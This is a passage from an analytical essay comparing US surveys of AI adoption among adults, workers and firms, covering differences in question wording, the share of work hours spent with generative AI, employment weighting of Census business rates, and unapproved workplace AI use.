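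Pew and Ipsos surveyed US adults within three weeks of each other in early 2026, both using panels recruited by address. Pew found that 49 percent ever used a chatbot, and Ipsos that 50 percent had used an AI service in the past week. The Ipsos figure is slightly higher even though it covers only the past week and Pew's covers any use at all.

The form of the question probably explains the discrepancy. Pew asked a single yes-or-no question about AI chatbots. Ipsos (2026) showed respondents a list of services and asked which they had used. A list reminds people of services they had forgotten, and someone who uses Gemini or Meta AI may not think of it as a chatbot. When Pew asked about individual products, the share who had ever used each one was higher than the share in the Ipsos survey who had used it in the past week, as expected. The figures were 44 percent and 31 percent for ChatGPT, and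 24 percent and 21 percent for Gemini.

Lists can also lead respondents to tick items carelessly. In its latest poll, Epoch AI (2026) included a fictitious service so that Ipsos could remove anyone who claimed to have used it. The poll also changed the wording from "past week" to "past 7 days", and Epoch AI warns that such changes may affect comparisons between waves.

Pew's own trend has a similar problem. Chatbot use rose from 33 percent of adults in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, but in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots. In the RPS experiment, removing that kind of filter raised reported use by five or six points. If the effect was similar at Pew, removing the filter could account for about a third of the sixteen-point increase. However, Pew also changed "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", which would lower the figure by excluding people who had tried a chatbot and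 stopped.

For workers, the surveys differ most on occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 40 percent of employees in Gallup's survey used AI at work at least a few times a year in the second quarter of 2025. The RPS rate had been 31 percent in November 2024. The two surveys largely agree about regular users, since 19 percent of Gallup's employees used AI a few times a week or more, and 18.7 percent of workers in the RPS had used generative AI for work on more than one day in the previous week. Gallup includes many more people who use AI occasionally, and it also asks about AI in general, not only generative AI. By February 2026, the Gallup figures had reached 50 percent for any use in a year and 28 percent for frequent use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

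| Survey in 2026 | Population | What counts as use | Share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University, August | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI | 60.8 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | All adults | Ever uses an AI chatbot | 49 |
| Ipsos, March | All adults | Used an AI service in the past week | 50 |
| Harvard University, August | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI for the job | 40.5 |
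| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Employed adults | Ever uses chatbots for tasks at work | 38 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Gallup, February | Employees | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 50 |

Even a single organisation can produce very different figures. In October 2025 Pew reported that roughly one in five US workers used AI on the job, and the following February it found 38 percent. Use is unlikely to have doubled in a few months, so most of the difference probably comes from how Pew asked the question.

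Journalists sometimes report household rates as if they were individual rates. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* says that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools, citing a Census Bureau survey from June 2025. In that survey, 57 percent of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. A household rate should be well above the individual rate, but *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2025) found that 54.6 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI, which is almost as high. The Census figure may be lower than expected because the survey includes retired people's households and because respondents may not know what family members do on their phones. Even so, the small gap between the two rates is the best reason to suspect that the RPS figures are too high.

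Surveys also differ on the direction of recent change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares three series on use at work. Two, from Gallup and from Bick and colleagues, were rising towards 50 percent, while a third, by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, showed a decline. Differences in wording can easily produce different levels, but unless the wording changed, they are less likely to make one series fall while the others rise. A change in who responds seems a likelier cause. The RPS's latest work figure, 40.5 percent, is also below the 44 percent publicised earlier, so a second series may have dipped.

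## The share of working hours spent with generative AI

When Bick, Blandin and Deming published their first survey results in September 2024, Narayanan called the paper a "hype case study", as Goldman (2024) reported in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*. He pointed out that the headline figure of about 40 percent of adults using generative AI would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. Bick, Blandin and Deming also estimated that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved generative AI. Narayanan called this a "glacial pace of adoption" compared with what AI's boosters had predicted. He added that people who spent thousands of dollars on early PCs used them more than once a month.

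The survey's answers on frequency partly support the objection that its adoption figure includes people who rarely use the technology. In the two 2024 waves combined, 26.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their job. About 10 percent of all workers were users who had used it on one day of the previous week or not at all, and the other 16 or 17 percent had used it on at least two days. The objection also applies to the computer figure, because the 1984 question set no minimum either, and a manager who used a terminal once a month could answer yes.

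The hours estimate that Narayanan quoted came from Bick and colleagues, economists who set out to measure both how many people use AI and how intensively they use it. They can compare only the number of users with 1984. The share of work hours better shows how much of the working week people spend with the technology, but calculating it takes more assumptions.

### From days and minutes to a share of hours

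Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week say whether they used it on one workday, on more than one, or on every workday. They then say how much time they spent "actively using" it on those days, choosing between less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. The survey also records how many days and hours they worked. The share of work hours is then:

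share of work hours = (total of days used × hours of use per day) / (total hours worked)

Because respondents choose ranges, each answer gives a lowest and a highest possible share of working hours. Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on more than one day but not every day, for 15 minutes to an hour on each day of use. This person used it for at least 15 minutes on two days, or 0.5 / 40 = 1.3 percent of their working hours, and at most an hour on four days, or 4 / 40 = 10 percent.

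In November 2024, 21.7 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These workers spent an estimated 6.0 to 24.9 percent of their working hours using it, based on adding up the lower and upper bounds for each worker. The other 78.3 percent count as zero, so the range for all workers is 0.217 × 6.0 to 0.217 × 24.9, or 1.3 to 5.4 percent.

Heavy users have a large influence on this result. About 8 percent of users reported using generative AI for more than four hours a day. If all of them did so on every day of a 40-hour week, each would have a lower bound of 50 percent, and together they would contribute about 4 of the 6.0 points in the lower bound for users. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how accurately this small group remembers its use. Some of them may have counted hours when a chatbot was open on their screen but they weren't using it.

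Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that they now publish a single figure, the midpoint of the two bounds. The midpoint is probably a little too high, because the upper bound combines the most days with the most minutes, and few people are at the top of both ranges. In the example above, the midpoint is 2.25 hours. But if such people used generative AI on three days on average, for about 37 minutes a day, the average would be just under 1.9 hours. The overestimate affects only people who used generative AI on several but not all workdays, because the number of days is known for everyone else. These people were about a third of weekly users in November 2024.

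### Why the published range rose, and the estimate for 2026

The published range was 0.5 to 3.5 percent in the first version of the paper, 1 to 5 percent in February 2025, and 1 to 7 percent in October 2025. All three ranges describe 2024, so the increases don't reflect growth in use.

The first range came from the August 2024 survey, in which the highest option was more than an hour a day. Someone who used a chatbot all afternoon gave the same answer as someone who used it for 70 minutes. The November survey split that option in two, and Bick and colleagues now exclude August from their series on hours because the answers aren't comparable.

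The second change seems to come from the correction for people who wrongly said they had never heard of generative AI. The correction raised the share of workers who had used it in the previous week to 27 percent. If the added users used it as intensively as the original ones, the bounds become 0.27 × 6.0 and 0.27 × 24.9, or 1.6 and 6.7 percent. Their midpoint is about 4.2 percent, close to the 4.1 percent that the FRED Blog gives for late 2024.

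The certification company AI CERTs reports the midpoint for August 2025, and the news site TechInformed reports the midpoint for early 2026.

| Survey wave | Share of work hours, percent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 4.1 | FRED Blog |
| August 2025 | 5.7 | AI CERTs |
| January to February 2026 | 5.2 | TechInformed |
| May 2026 | 6.3 | FRED Blog |
| August 2026 | 5.3 | Harvard University |

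The newest estimate, from Harvard University's tracker, is that workers spend 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI, or about 25 minutes per eight-hour day, averaged over all workers. If the 40.5 percent of workers who used it for their job in that survey wave worked the same hours as other people, they spent about 13 percent of their time on it, or about five hours of a 40-hour week. If the upper bound of the estimate is still about four times the lower bound, as it was in November 2024, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.5 percent.

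Most of the growth since 2024 in the share of work hours spent with generative AI has come from additional users. The share of workers who had used it for their job in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. With no change in hours per user, that increase would have raised the share of work hours from 4.1 to 5.7 percent. The actual figure for May 2026 was 6.3 percent. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily", but Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours of use among people who use it for work have been flat since November 2024. Both could be right, because newcomers probably start with light use and pull the average down, which would hide any increase in hours among people who started in 2023 or 2024.

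Averages across the economy also combine jobs with very different levels of use. In November 2024, workers in computing, mathematical and management occupations spent 9 to 12 percent of their hours using generative AI, counting non-users as zero, while those in personal services spent 1.3 percent. Among industries, information had the highest share, at 14 percent.

The quarterly figures for single occupations are too noisy to show much about trends. For production workers, the share fell from 5.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.7 percent in the fourth, then returned to 5.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. For scientists, Bick and colleagues report that it rose from 3.2 percent in the third quarter to 12.7 percent in the fourth, then fell to 10.1 percent. Scientists can hardly have quadrupled their use so quickly, so small samples probably explain much of that jump.

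### Daily and weekly use at work

People can report how often they use AI more easily than how many minutes they spend on it. Since 2023, Gallup has asked US employees about this frequency. In August 2026, 16 percent used AI in their role every day and 32 percent at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The 2023 figures below come from *AI at Work, Quantified*, and the 2025 figures come from Kemp's earlier report. The first two rows for 2026 come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

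| Date | Daily, percent | A few times a week or more, percent | A few times a year or more, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 11 | no figure |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 8 | 19 | 40 |
| August 2025 | 10 | 23 | 45 |
| February 2026 | 13 | 28 | 50 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 15 | 30 | 52 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 32 | 53 |

Daily use doubled in little more than a year while overall use grew by about a third, so daily users rose from a fifth of all users to three tenths. The objection that adoption figures include people who rarely use AI is weaker against the 2026 figures than it was in 2024. It still has some force, because the 53 percent who use AI include 21 percent who use it less often than a few times a week.

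Daily use has grown quickly while hours per user have stayed flat, which is a little surprising. The two surveys count different kinds of use, so the results may not conflict. If they do, the simplest explanation is that people use AI more often but for less time each session. A worker who went from one 40-minute session a week to five 8-minute sessions would become a daily user in Gallup's survey without spending any more time on AI.

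Daily use is 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services, and between 8 and 17 percent in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

Heavy use seems concentrated in a small group. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45 percent of workers used AI for work at least once a month, but 9 percent of workers accounted for more than half of the hours that workers said AI saved them. Hours saved differ from hours spent, but the two are closely related in the Real-Time Population Survey.

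### Widespread but shallow

The share of working hours shows how much time people spend with generative AI, but not which parts of their jobs they use it for. The first surveys gave workers a list of ten broad activities. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* reports that 57 percent of those who used AI at work used it for writing, and that more than 25 percent used it for each activity on the list. But "writing" covers both a lawyer's contract and a shop assistant's email, and the list couldn't show how many people did each activity without AI.

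*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* addresses both problems by starting from each worker's occupation. Respondents type in a job title and choose from suggested matches. The survey then shows them the ten most important tasks for that occupation, drawn from about 2,000 in O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Labor Department. They select the tasks they actually perform, 4.7 on average, and those who use generative AI say which of these tasks it regularly helps with. The result is an adoption rate for each task:

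task adoption rate = (workers who use generative AI for the task) / (workers who perform the task)

Nearly 14,000 workers answered these questions in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI, and in 40 percent of occupations, more than half did. Adoption was much lower for individual tasks. Just over 40 percent of tasks had adoption rates above 20 percent, fewer than 3 percent had rates above 50 percent, and none reached 70 percent.

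Of the people who read documents to gather technical information, 61.3 percent used AI for it, the highest rate for any task. Preparing research reports came next, at 60.7 percent. For driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients and several other tasks, no respondent reported using AI. These zeros are imprecise because the economists included any task with at least 20 responses. If a tenth of workers used AI for a task, a sample of 20 would have about a 12 percent chance of including none of them (0.9^20 = 0.12).

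An occupation can have a very high adoption rate even though none of its tasks does. The rate among computer and information research scientists was 87.3 percent. If a worker performs five tasks and has an independent 30 percent chance of using AI for each, the chance of using it for at least one is 1 - 0.7^5, or 83 percent. In practice the chances aren't independent, since some workers use AI for many more tasks than others do, but the example shows how a large majority of workers in an occupation can count as users while most of its tasks are still done without AI.

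"Shallow" here describes how many people use AI for a given task, not how much of the task AI does. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a title counts the same as one who has it draft the whole report. The task rates are therefore a more detailed measure of breadth, and they complement the share of hours but don't explain it.

The tasks in a job explain only part of who uses AI. Several research groups have scored occupations by their exposure, meaning how far AI could in principle help with the work. Depending on the score, exposure accounts for between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations. One score implied that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8 percent did. Bick and colleagues point to the sensitive records these workers handle as a reason. Special education teachers (70.9 percent) and laundry and dry-cleaning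 workers (49.0 percent) used AI at about double their predicted rates. Workers who have freedom over how they do their jobs often seem to find uses that the scores missed.

Differences between people doing the same work are harder to explain. Age, education and sex account for little of them. Experience matters more, since workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, though this could be because enthusiasts started early. Workers whose tasks suit AI are also more likely to use it outside work, which is better evidence that people apply what they learn in one setting to another. If Bick and colleagues are right about this, adoption within each task will keep rising as people gain experience, even if the tools stop improving.

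### Computers in 1984, and agents that work alone

The government's 1984 survey didn't record how often or how long people used a computer, as Bick and colleagues note, so it can't be used to compare these hours with the hours people spent on computers in the early 1980s. The finding that generative AI spread faster at work than the PC therefore applies only to the number of users.

A rough calculation suggests that computers may well have taken up a larger share of work hours in 1984 than generative AI did in August 2026. Generative AI's share was 5.3 percent. To match it, the 25 percent of workers who used a computer in 1984 would have had to spend about a fifth of their time on it (5.3 / 25 = 21 percent). That doesn't seem like much for a typist with a word processor or a clerk at a terminal, and secretaries and other office staff were among the main early users. Computer use was also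 more concentrated, with usage rates above 50 percent in three occupation groups and below 10 percent in two, whereas the rate for generative AI in 2024 was between 15 and 50 percent in every group. Narayanan's remark that early PC owners used their machines more than once a month was probably right about offices too, though nobody measured office use well enough to confirm it.

Hours of active use also have a problem specific to AI, which is that an agent can take a short instruction and then work for hours while the person who gave it does something else. If someone spends ten minutes writing instructions and checking the result, the survey should record ten minutes, whether the agent worked for one minute or six hours. Adding the agent's running time wouldn't fix this, because one person can run several agents at once, and the total could exceed the hours that person worked.

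The measure can fall because the tools have improved. Suppose an analyst spends two hours of a 40-hour week getting a usable report from a chatbot, mostly by correcting its mistakes, and later needs only half an hour with a better model. The analyst's share of hours drops from 5 percent to 1.25 percent, although AI now does more of the work. Conversely, a bad tool can raise the share if employees have to spend more time correcting its output.

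The survey misses some use entirely, because people may not realise that the writing suggestions in their email program come from generative AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. The share of hours is still a reasonable measure of intensity for office workers who type prompts into a chatbot. It is much less useful for programmers who hand whole tasks to agents, and it probably understates their use the most.

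## Surveys of firms, and why they report anything from 20 to 90 percent

Results vary far more across surveys of firms than across surveys of workers. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares a Census Bureau estimate that 19.8 percent of US businesses used AI in spring 2026 with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey from about the same time, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used it regularly. Benaich cautions that such a difference doesn't mean either source is wrong. That is mostly fair, since the two surveys covered very different firms. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, and there is good reason to think the Census figure is too low.

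Most of these surveys ask about AI in general, so a bank that has used machine learning to detect fraud for ten years counts as a user even if nobody there has used a chatbot.

### How the Census Bureau asks

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the US government's most frequent measure of AI use in firms. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample contains about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees. The Bureau divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business reports every twelve weeks for a year. The form takes about nine minutes and mainly covers ordinary matters such as revenue, prices and hiring.

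The AI question covers only two weeks, and the Census Bureau puts the exact dates on the form. A firm that used a chatbot to prepare its accounts in March and hasn't used one since counts as a non-user in June.

The Census paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* pools answers from some 117,000 businesses in the winter of 2025–26. Only about 10 percent of the businesses surveyed responded, but a firm's interest in AI probably has little influence on whether it answers a questionnaire that is mostly about business conditions. That interest is more likely to matter when a survey is openly about AI.

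In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026). The published rate keeps them in the denominator, which in effect treats their firms as non-users, as Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*. Leaving them out would raise a rate of 18 percent to about 20 percent (18 / 0.895). If all their firms used AI, the rate would be about 29 percent, still far below 90 percent.

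Firms also say whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and so far their predictions have been accurate. At the start of 2025 about 9 percent planned to use it, and Allen found that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. The following winter 22 percent expected to use it, and in July 2026 between 21.5 and 21.8 percent did. Respondents seem to understand the question fairly consistently, whatever they take it to mean.

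### Three wordings

The survey first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7 percent of businesses said they had used it in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that this share had risen to about 10 percent by late 2025. The question at that time was whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the bureau chose this phrase to capture substantial use, as opposed to simple tasks like drafting emails.

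The distinction is hard to apply. A law firm whose lawyers draft contracts with a chatbot is using AI to produce a service. A furniture maker that uses the same chatbot to write advertisements isn't using it to produce furniture, and could reasonably answer no.

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". The rate in the first survey with the new wording was 17.3 percent. Most of the jump, six or seven percentage points, came from the new wording rather than real growth. Allen calculates that the old series had risen 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point.

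The jump also differed between industries, as the furniture example suggests. The rate rose by 159 percent, or 7.5 percentage points, in manufacturing and by 47 percent, or 10.6 points, in professional services. Many manufacturers evidently used AI in the office but not on the production line. Consultants and accountants sell office work, so a larger share of the AI users among them had already answered yes to the narrower question. Even under the broader wording, more than six in ten businesses in the information sector, which had the highest rate, did not use AI, according to the think tank EIG.

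Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the third wording, used from October 19, 2026, asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by an explanation that this is what people used to call AI. The Bureau changed the term because of Executive Order 14434, which President Trump's administration issued in September. It also changed the examples, which had been machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The new ones include "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding", which is much closer to what most firms do with chatbots.

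The figures for 2023 and late 2025 below come from Tabarrok. The others come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied republishes the Census rates from November 2025 onwards.

| Wording | Two weeks ending | Share of businesses, percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7 |
| AI in producing goods or services | Late 2025 | about 10 |
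| AI in any business function | November 16, 2025 | 17.3 |
| AI in any business function | October 4, 2026 | 24.6 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | October 18, 2026 | 24.2 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | November 1, 2026 | 25.0 |

These rates appear under different dates in the Bureau's own articles. Kent Applied dates each rate by the two weeks the question covers, while the Bureau's article uses the two weeks in which it collected the answers. For example, the Bureau's 19.8 percent for May 3, 2026 is listed by Kent Applied under April 19.

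The new term seems to have made no difference to the national rate. The drop from 24.6 to 24.2 percent is within sampling error, which is at least 0.6 points either way for a survey with about 20,000 responses. A better check is to compare each panel with its own answers twelve weeks earlier. The two panels that received the "Super Intelligence" question reported increases of 2.4 and 2.6 points. The five panels before them, which answered the old question both times, had reported increases of 1.8 to 3.2 points, averaging 2.6. The odd term may have put some firms off while the better examples reminded others of what they use, so that the two effects cancelled out, but two surveys are too few to tell.

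### Business functions, and the weight of large firms

When the Bureau broadened its question, it also added a temporary supplement on AI use in 15 business functions. Among firms that used AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. Most firms that used AI, 57 percent, used it in three functions or fewer. A single use in one function is enough for a firm to count as an adopter, so the national rate includes many firms where most work is unchanged.

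In answer to a separate question in the supplement, 23 percent of firms said their workers used AI in their tasks, more than the 18 percent that used AI in a business function. Some firms evidently don't count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the firm. Where workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85 percent), searching for information or technical help (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent). Here too, most firms reported only a few uses, with 65 percent naming three tasks or fewer.

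All these rates count every firm equally. Weighting firms by employment raises the 18 percent rate to 32 percent. To see how the same answers can produce such different results, suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each, of which 18 use AI, and 10 firms with 200 employees each, of which 4 use it.

| | Firms | Firms using AI | Employees | Employees of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
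| Small firms | 90 | 18 | 450 | 90 |
| Large firms | 10 | 4 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 2,450 | 890 |

The firm rate is 22 / 100, or 22 percent. The employment-weighted rate is 890 / 2,450, or about 36 percent. Small firms almost entirely determine the first figure because they are 90 of the 100 firms, and large firms determine the second because they employ 82 percent of the people.

The real US economy is even more lopsided. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of all firms but have 56.2 percent of employment, while those with fewer than 50 are 95 percent of firms and have 26.6 percent. Weighting Willison's averages for each firm size, which run to early October 2026, by these employment shares gives a rate of about 34 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the average for the top group counts a firm with 50,000 employees the same as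 one with 250, and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

Which rate is better depends on the question. Someone selling accounting software to small businesses needs the firm rate. The employment-weighted rate is more informative for studying AI's effect on the economy.

### Earlier surveys, and the missing one for computers

Large firms had an even bigger lead before ChatGPT. Dinlersoz and colleagues describe two earlier sets of questions in the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. In the first, fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2017, but those firms had 18 percent of employees. The second asked about AI by name and covered 2016 to 2018. It found that 3.2 percent of firms used AI, and that those firms had 12.6 percent of employees. The employment-weighted rate was therefore three to four times the firm rate, whereas in the winter of 2025–26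 it was less than twice as high. A plausible reason the gap narrowed is that a small firm can start using a chatbot without the data, specialists and integration work that earlier AI systems needed.

These older surveys show that wording affected the results long before the Bureau's changes of 2025 and 2026. The two rounds covered overlapping years, yet asking about a list of technologies produced nearly double the rate that asking about "AI" did. In a 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, 23 percent used some form of AI, but only 13 percent did under a stricter definition similar to the one in the Annual Business Survey.

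No comparable series exists for computers and the internet. In its Survey of Manufacturing Technology, run in 1988, 1991 and 1993, the Bureau asked only manufacturers about 17 technologies, such as computer-aided design, robots and programmable controllers. The first survey came seven years after the IBM PC went on sale. In a 1999 supplement, the Bureau asked factories seven detailed questions about their computer networks and software. Economy-wide figures on firms' capital spending start in 1993, but they show how much firms spent, not whether they used computers. Jarmin, in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, judges that the Bureau is much better placed to measure AI than it was to measure the digital economy in 1999.

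Economists therefore can't use official data to compare how fast US firms adopted AI and the PC, as they can for workers using the government's 1984 question about computers. A claim that businesses are adopting AI faster than they adopted the PC has to rest on surveys of their employees or on sales figures.

The gap exists partly because a statistical agency has to guess which technologies will matter. Dinlersoz and colleagues describe one wrong guess, when the Bureau asked shops about self-checkout in its 2017 economic census because it expected the technology to become ubiquitous. Some supermarket chains then removed their machines, and Amazon opened shops with no checkout. The Bureau was early with AI, sending out its first questions more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

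### Executives, McKinsey and the UK government

Surveys of managers report much higher rates. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior leaders of US firms about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen reports that 78 percent of employees worked at firms that used AI, and 54 percent at firms that used large language models. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives in four countries, found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

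Firm size accounts for about a quarter of the 60-point gap between the Atlanta survey and the Census rate of 18 percent, less than the considerable share Allen thinks is likely. More than a quarter of the firms in the Atlanta survey have at least 250 employees, compared with 2.2 percent of those in the Census sample, and the Atlanta figures are weighted by employment. In the later Census paper, weighting the answers by employment raises the Census rate from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points.

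The other 46 points must come from the questions and the people answering them. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use, even after the change of wording. Executives may know more about what their firms do than whoever fills in the Census form, and they may feel pressure to look up to date. The results for generative AI are much closer together. Weighted by employment, workers use AI in their tasks at 41 percent of firms in the Census supplement, compared with 54 percent for language models in the Atlanta survey. Respondents seem to differ most in how they interpret the broad word "AI".

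McKinsey's survey differs from the Census in nearly every respect. According to Benaich, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered it between May 4 and June 8, 2026. McKinsey weights respondents by their country's share of world output, not by the number or size of its firms. Thirty-six percent of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Such companies are a tiny fraction of all businesses, and nearly all would be in the top 0.9 percent of US firms by employment.

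Still, firm size can't explain the whole difference either. The Census rate for firms with at least 250 employees was 37 percent in spring 2026. It had reached 50 to 60 percent during the winter for very large firms in information, finance and professional services, which are roughly the closest match in the Census data to McKinsey's respondents. The look-back window probably matters little, because a firm that uses AI regularly will nearly always have used it in the past two weeks. A more likely cause is that people who agree to answer a consultancy's questions about AI tend to work at organisations interested in it.

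Far fewer than nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents say their organisations are scaling AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that the share at billion-dollar organisations was 40 percent, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 28 percent overall (0.36 × 40 + 0.64 × 22). Only about two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling agents that write software, the best-established kind. So even in a sample tilted towards large and interested companies, fewer than a third have got beyond trials with the technology that might reorganise their work.

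The British government's survey is a more useful comparison because, like the Census, it tries to represent all businesses. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews from January to April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32 percent of businesses were using AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier. The sample is too large for chance to explain the doubling.

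Over the same months the US rate was between 17.5 and 19.8 percent. Neither large firms nor timing can account for a gap of 12 to 15 points, but the survey method might. An interviewer can explain what counts as AI, whereas owners of small US businesses read a form whose examples included "natural language processing", a phrase few people would connect with ChatGPT. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) was also entirely about AI, which may have attracted firms with something to say about it. British firms may really use AI more, but changing a few words moved the US rate by six or seven points, so results from two different questionnaires are weak evidence of a difference between the countries.

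| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | How answers count | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data, November 2026 | US businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | Each firm equally | 25.0 |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, winter 2025–26 | US businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | By employees | 32 |
| Ingham, on the UK survey, early 2026 | UK businesses, by telephone | Business uses AI | Representative sample of businesses | 32 |
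| Allen, on the Atlanta survey, November 2025 | Senior leaders of US firms | Firm uses AI | By employees | 78 |
| Benaich, on McKinsey's survey, May to June 2026 | People at organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | By country's share of world output | nearly 90 |

Payment records give a figure in the middle of this range. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of US businesses in the payments company Ramp's sample were buying AI products.

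### More users than the firms can account for

A comparison with worker survey data suggests that the Census rates are too low. If workers used AI only at firms that reported using it, the share of workers who use AI could be no higher than the employment-weighted rate, and would equal it only if every employee at those firms used AI. But 40.7 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, when the Census rate was 32 percent.

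The workers' survey includes government employees and the self-employed, whom the Census sample excludes, but they are a minority of the workforce and would have to use AI at implausibly high rates to account for the difference. The online panel may also overstate use by a few points. That would explain little of the gap, because many employees of adopting firms don't use AI, so the Census rate should be well above the workers' rate instead of below it.

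Firms where workers use AI in their tasks account for 41 percent of employment. That is closer to the workers' own answers, but it would match them only if everyone at those firms used AI. Some respondents must therefore be answering no for firms whose employees use it. Allen doubts that use hidden from management is still a major reason surveys differ, because executives report such high rates. That is a reasonable argument about executives, but the person who fills in a nine-minute government form may know much less about whether colleagues use AI.

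## Workers who use AI without their employer's approval

In November 2025, 40.7 percent of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, while about 18 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. A popular explanation for the gap is "shadow AI", meaning that employees do their work with AI tools their employer has neither provided nor approved. This surely explains part of the gap, but some of it comes from firms that know their staff use chatbots and don't count this as use by the firm.

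### What employment weighting leaves unexplained

The two rates are 23 points apart, and weighting firms by employment, which gives 32 percent, closes 14 of those points. More than nine points remain to be explained, because not everyone at a firm with AI uses it. If u is the proportion of employees who use AI at firms that report using it, and v is the proportion at all other firms, then:

40.7 = 32 × u + 68 × v

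Suppose u is 0.7, which is only a guess. Firms that report AI then account for 22.4 of the 40.7 points. The other 18.3 points, or 45 percent of all users, are people at firms that report none, and v works out at 0.27. Even if u were 0.9, 29 percent of users would work at firms that report no AI. (This ignores government employees and the self-employed.)

The wording of survey questions explains some of the remainder. Firms that say their workers use AI in their tasks employ 41 percent of workers. Using 41 percent instead of 32, and keeping u at 0.7, reduces the remainder from 18.3 percentage points to 12.

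The AI company TinyFish broke down the same Census data. At 14.4 percent of firms, both the firm and its workers used AI. At 6.8 percent only the workers did, and at 2.5 percent only the firm did. One respondent answered both questions for each firm, so at the 6.8 percent, that person knew about the workers' use but didn't count it as the firm's. The questions also covered different periods, two weeks and six months, so some of these firms may not have used AI recently.

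That leaves respondents who don't know what their colleagues do. Executives reported language model use at firms with 54 percent of employment. If three quarters of the employees at those firms used AI, they would account for nearly every user in the workers' survey. That fits Allen's doubt about hidden use. But an executive who reports use may be thinking of employees' personal accounts, so the answer doesn't show that the firm supplied any AI tools.

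The workers' survey does not seem to overstate use, which would have explained part of the puzzle. The think tank Brookings, using a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center, did find that only about one in five respondents used AI in their professional lives, but it surveyed adults in general, so the share among people with jobs must be higher. In a July 2026 poll by Epoch AI, which also used a probability-based panel, 469 of 1,103 employed adults (43 percent before weighting) had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days.

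### Who provides the tools

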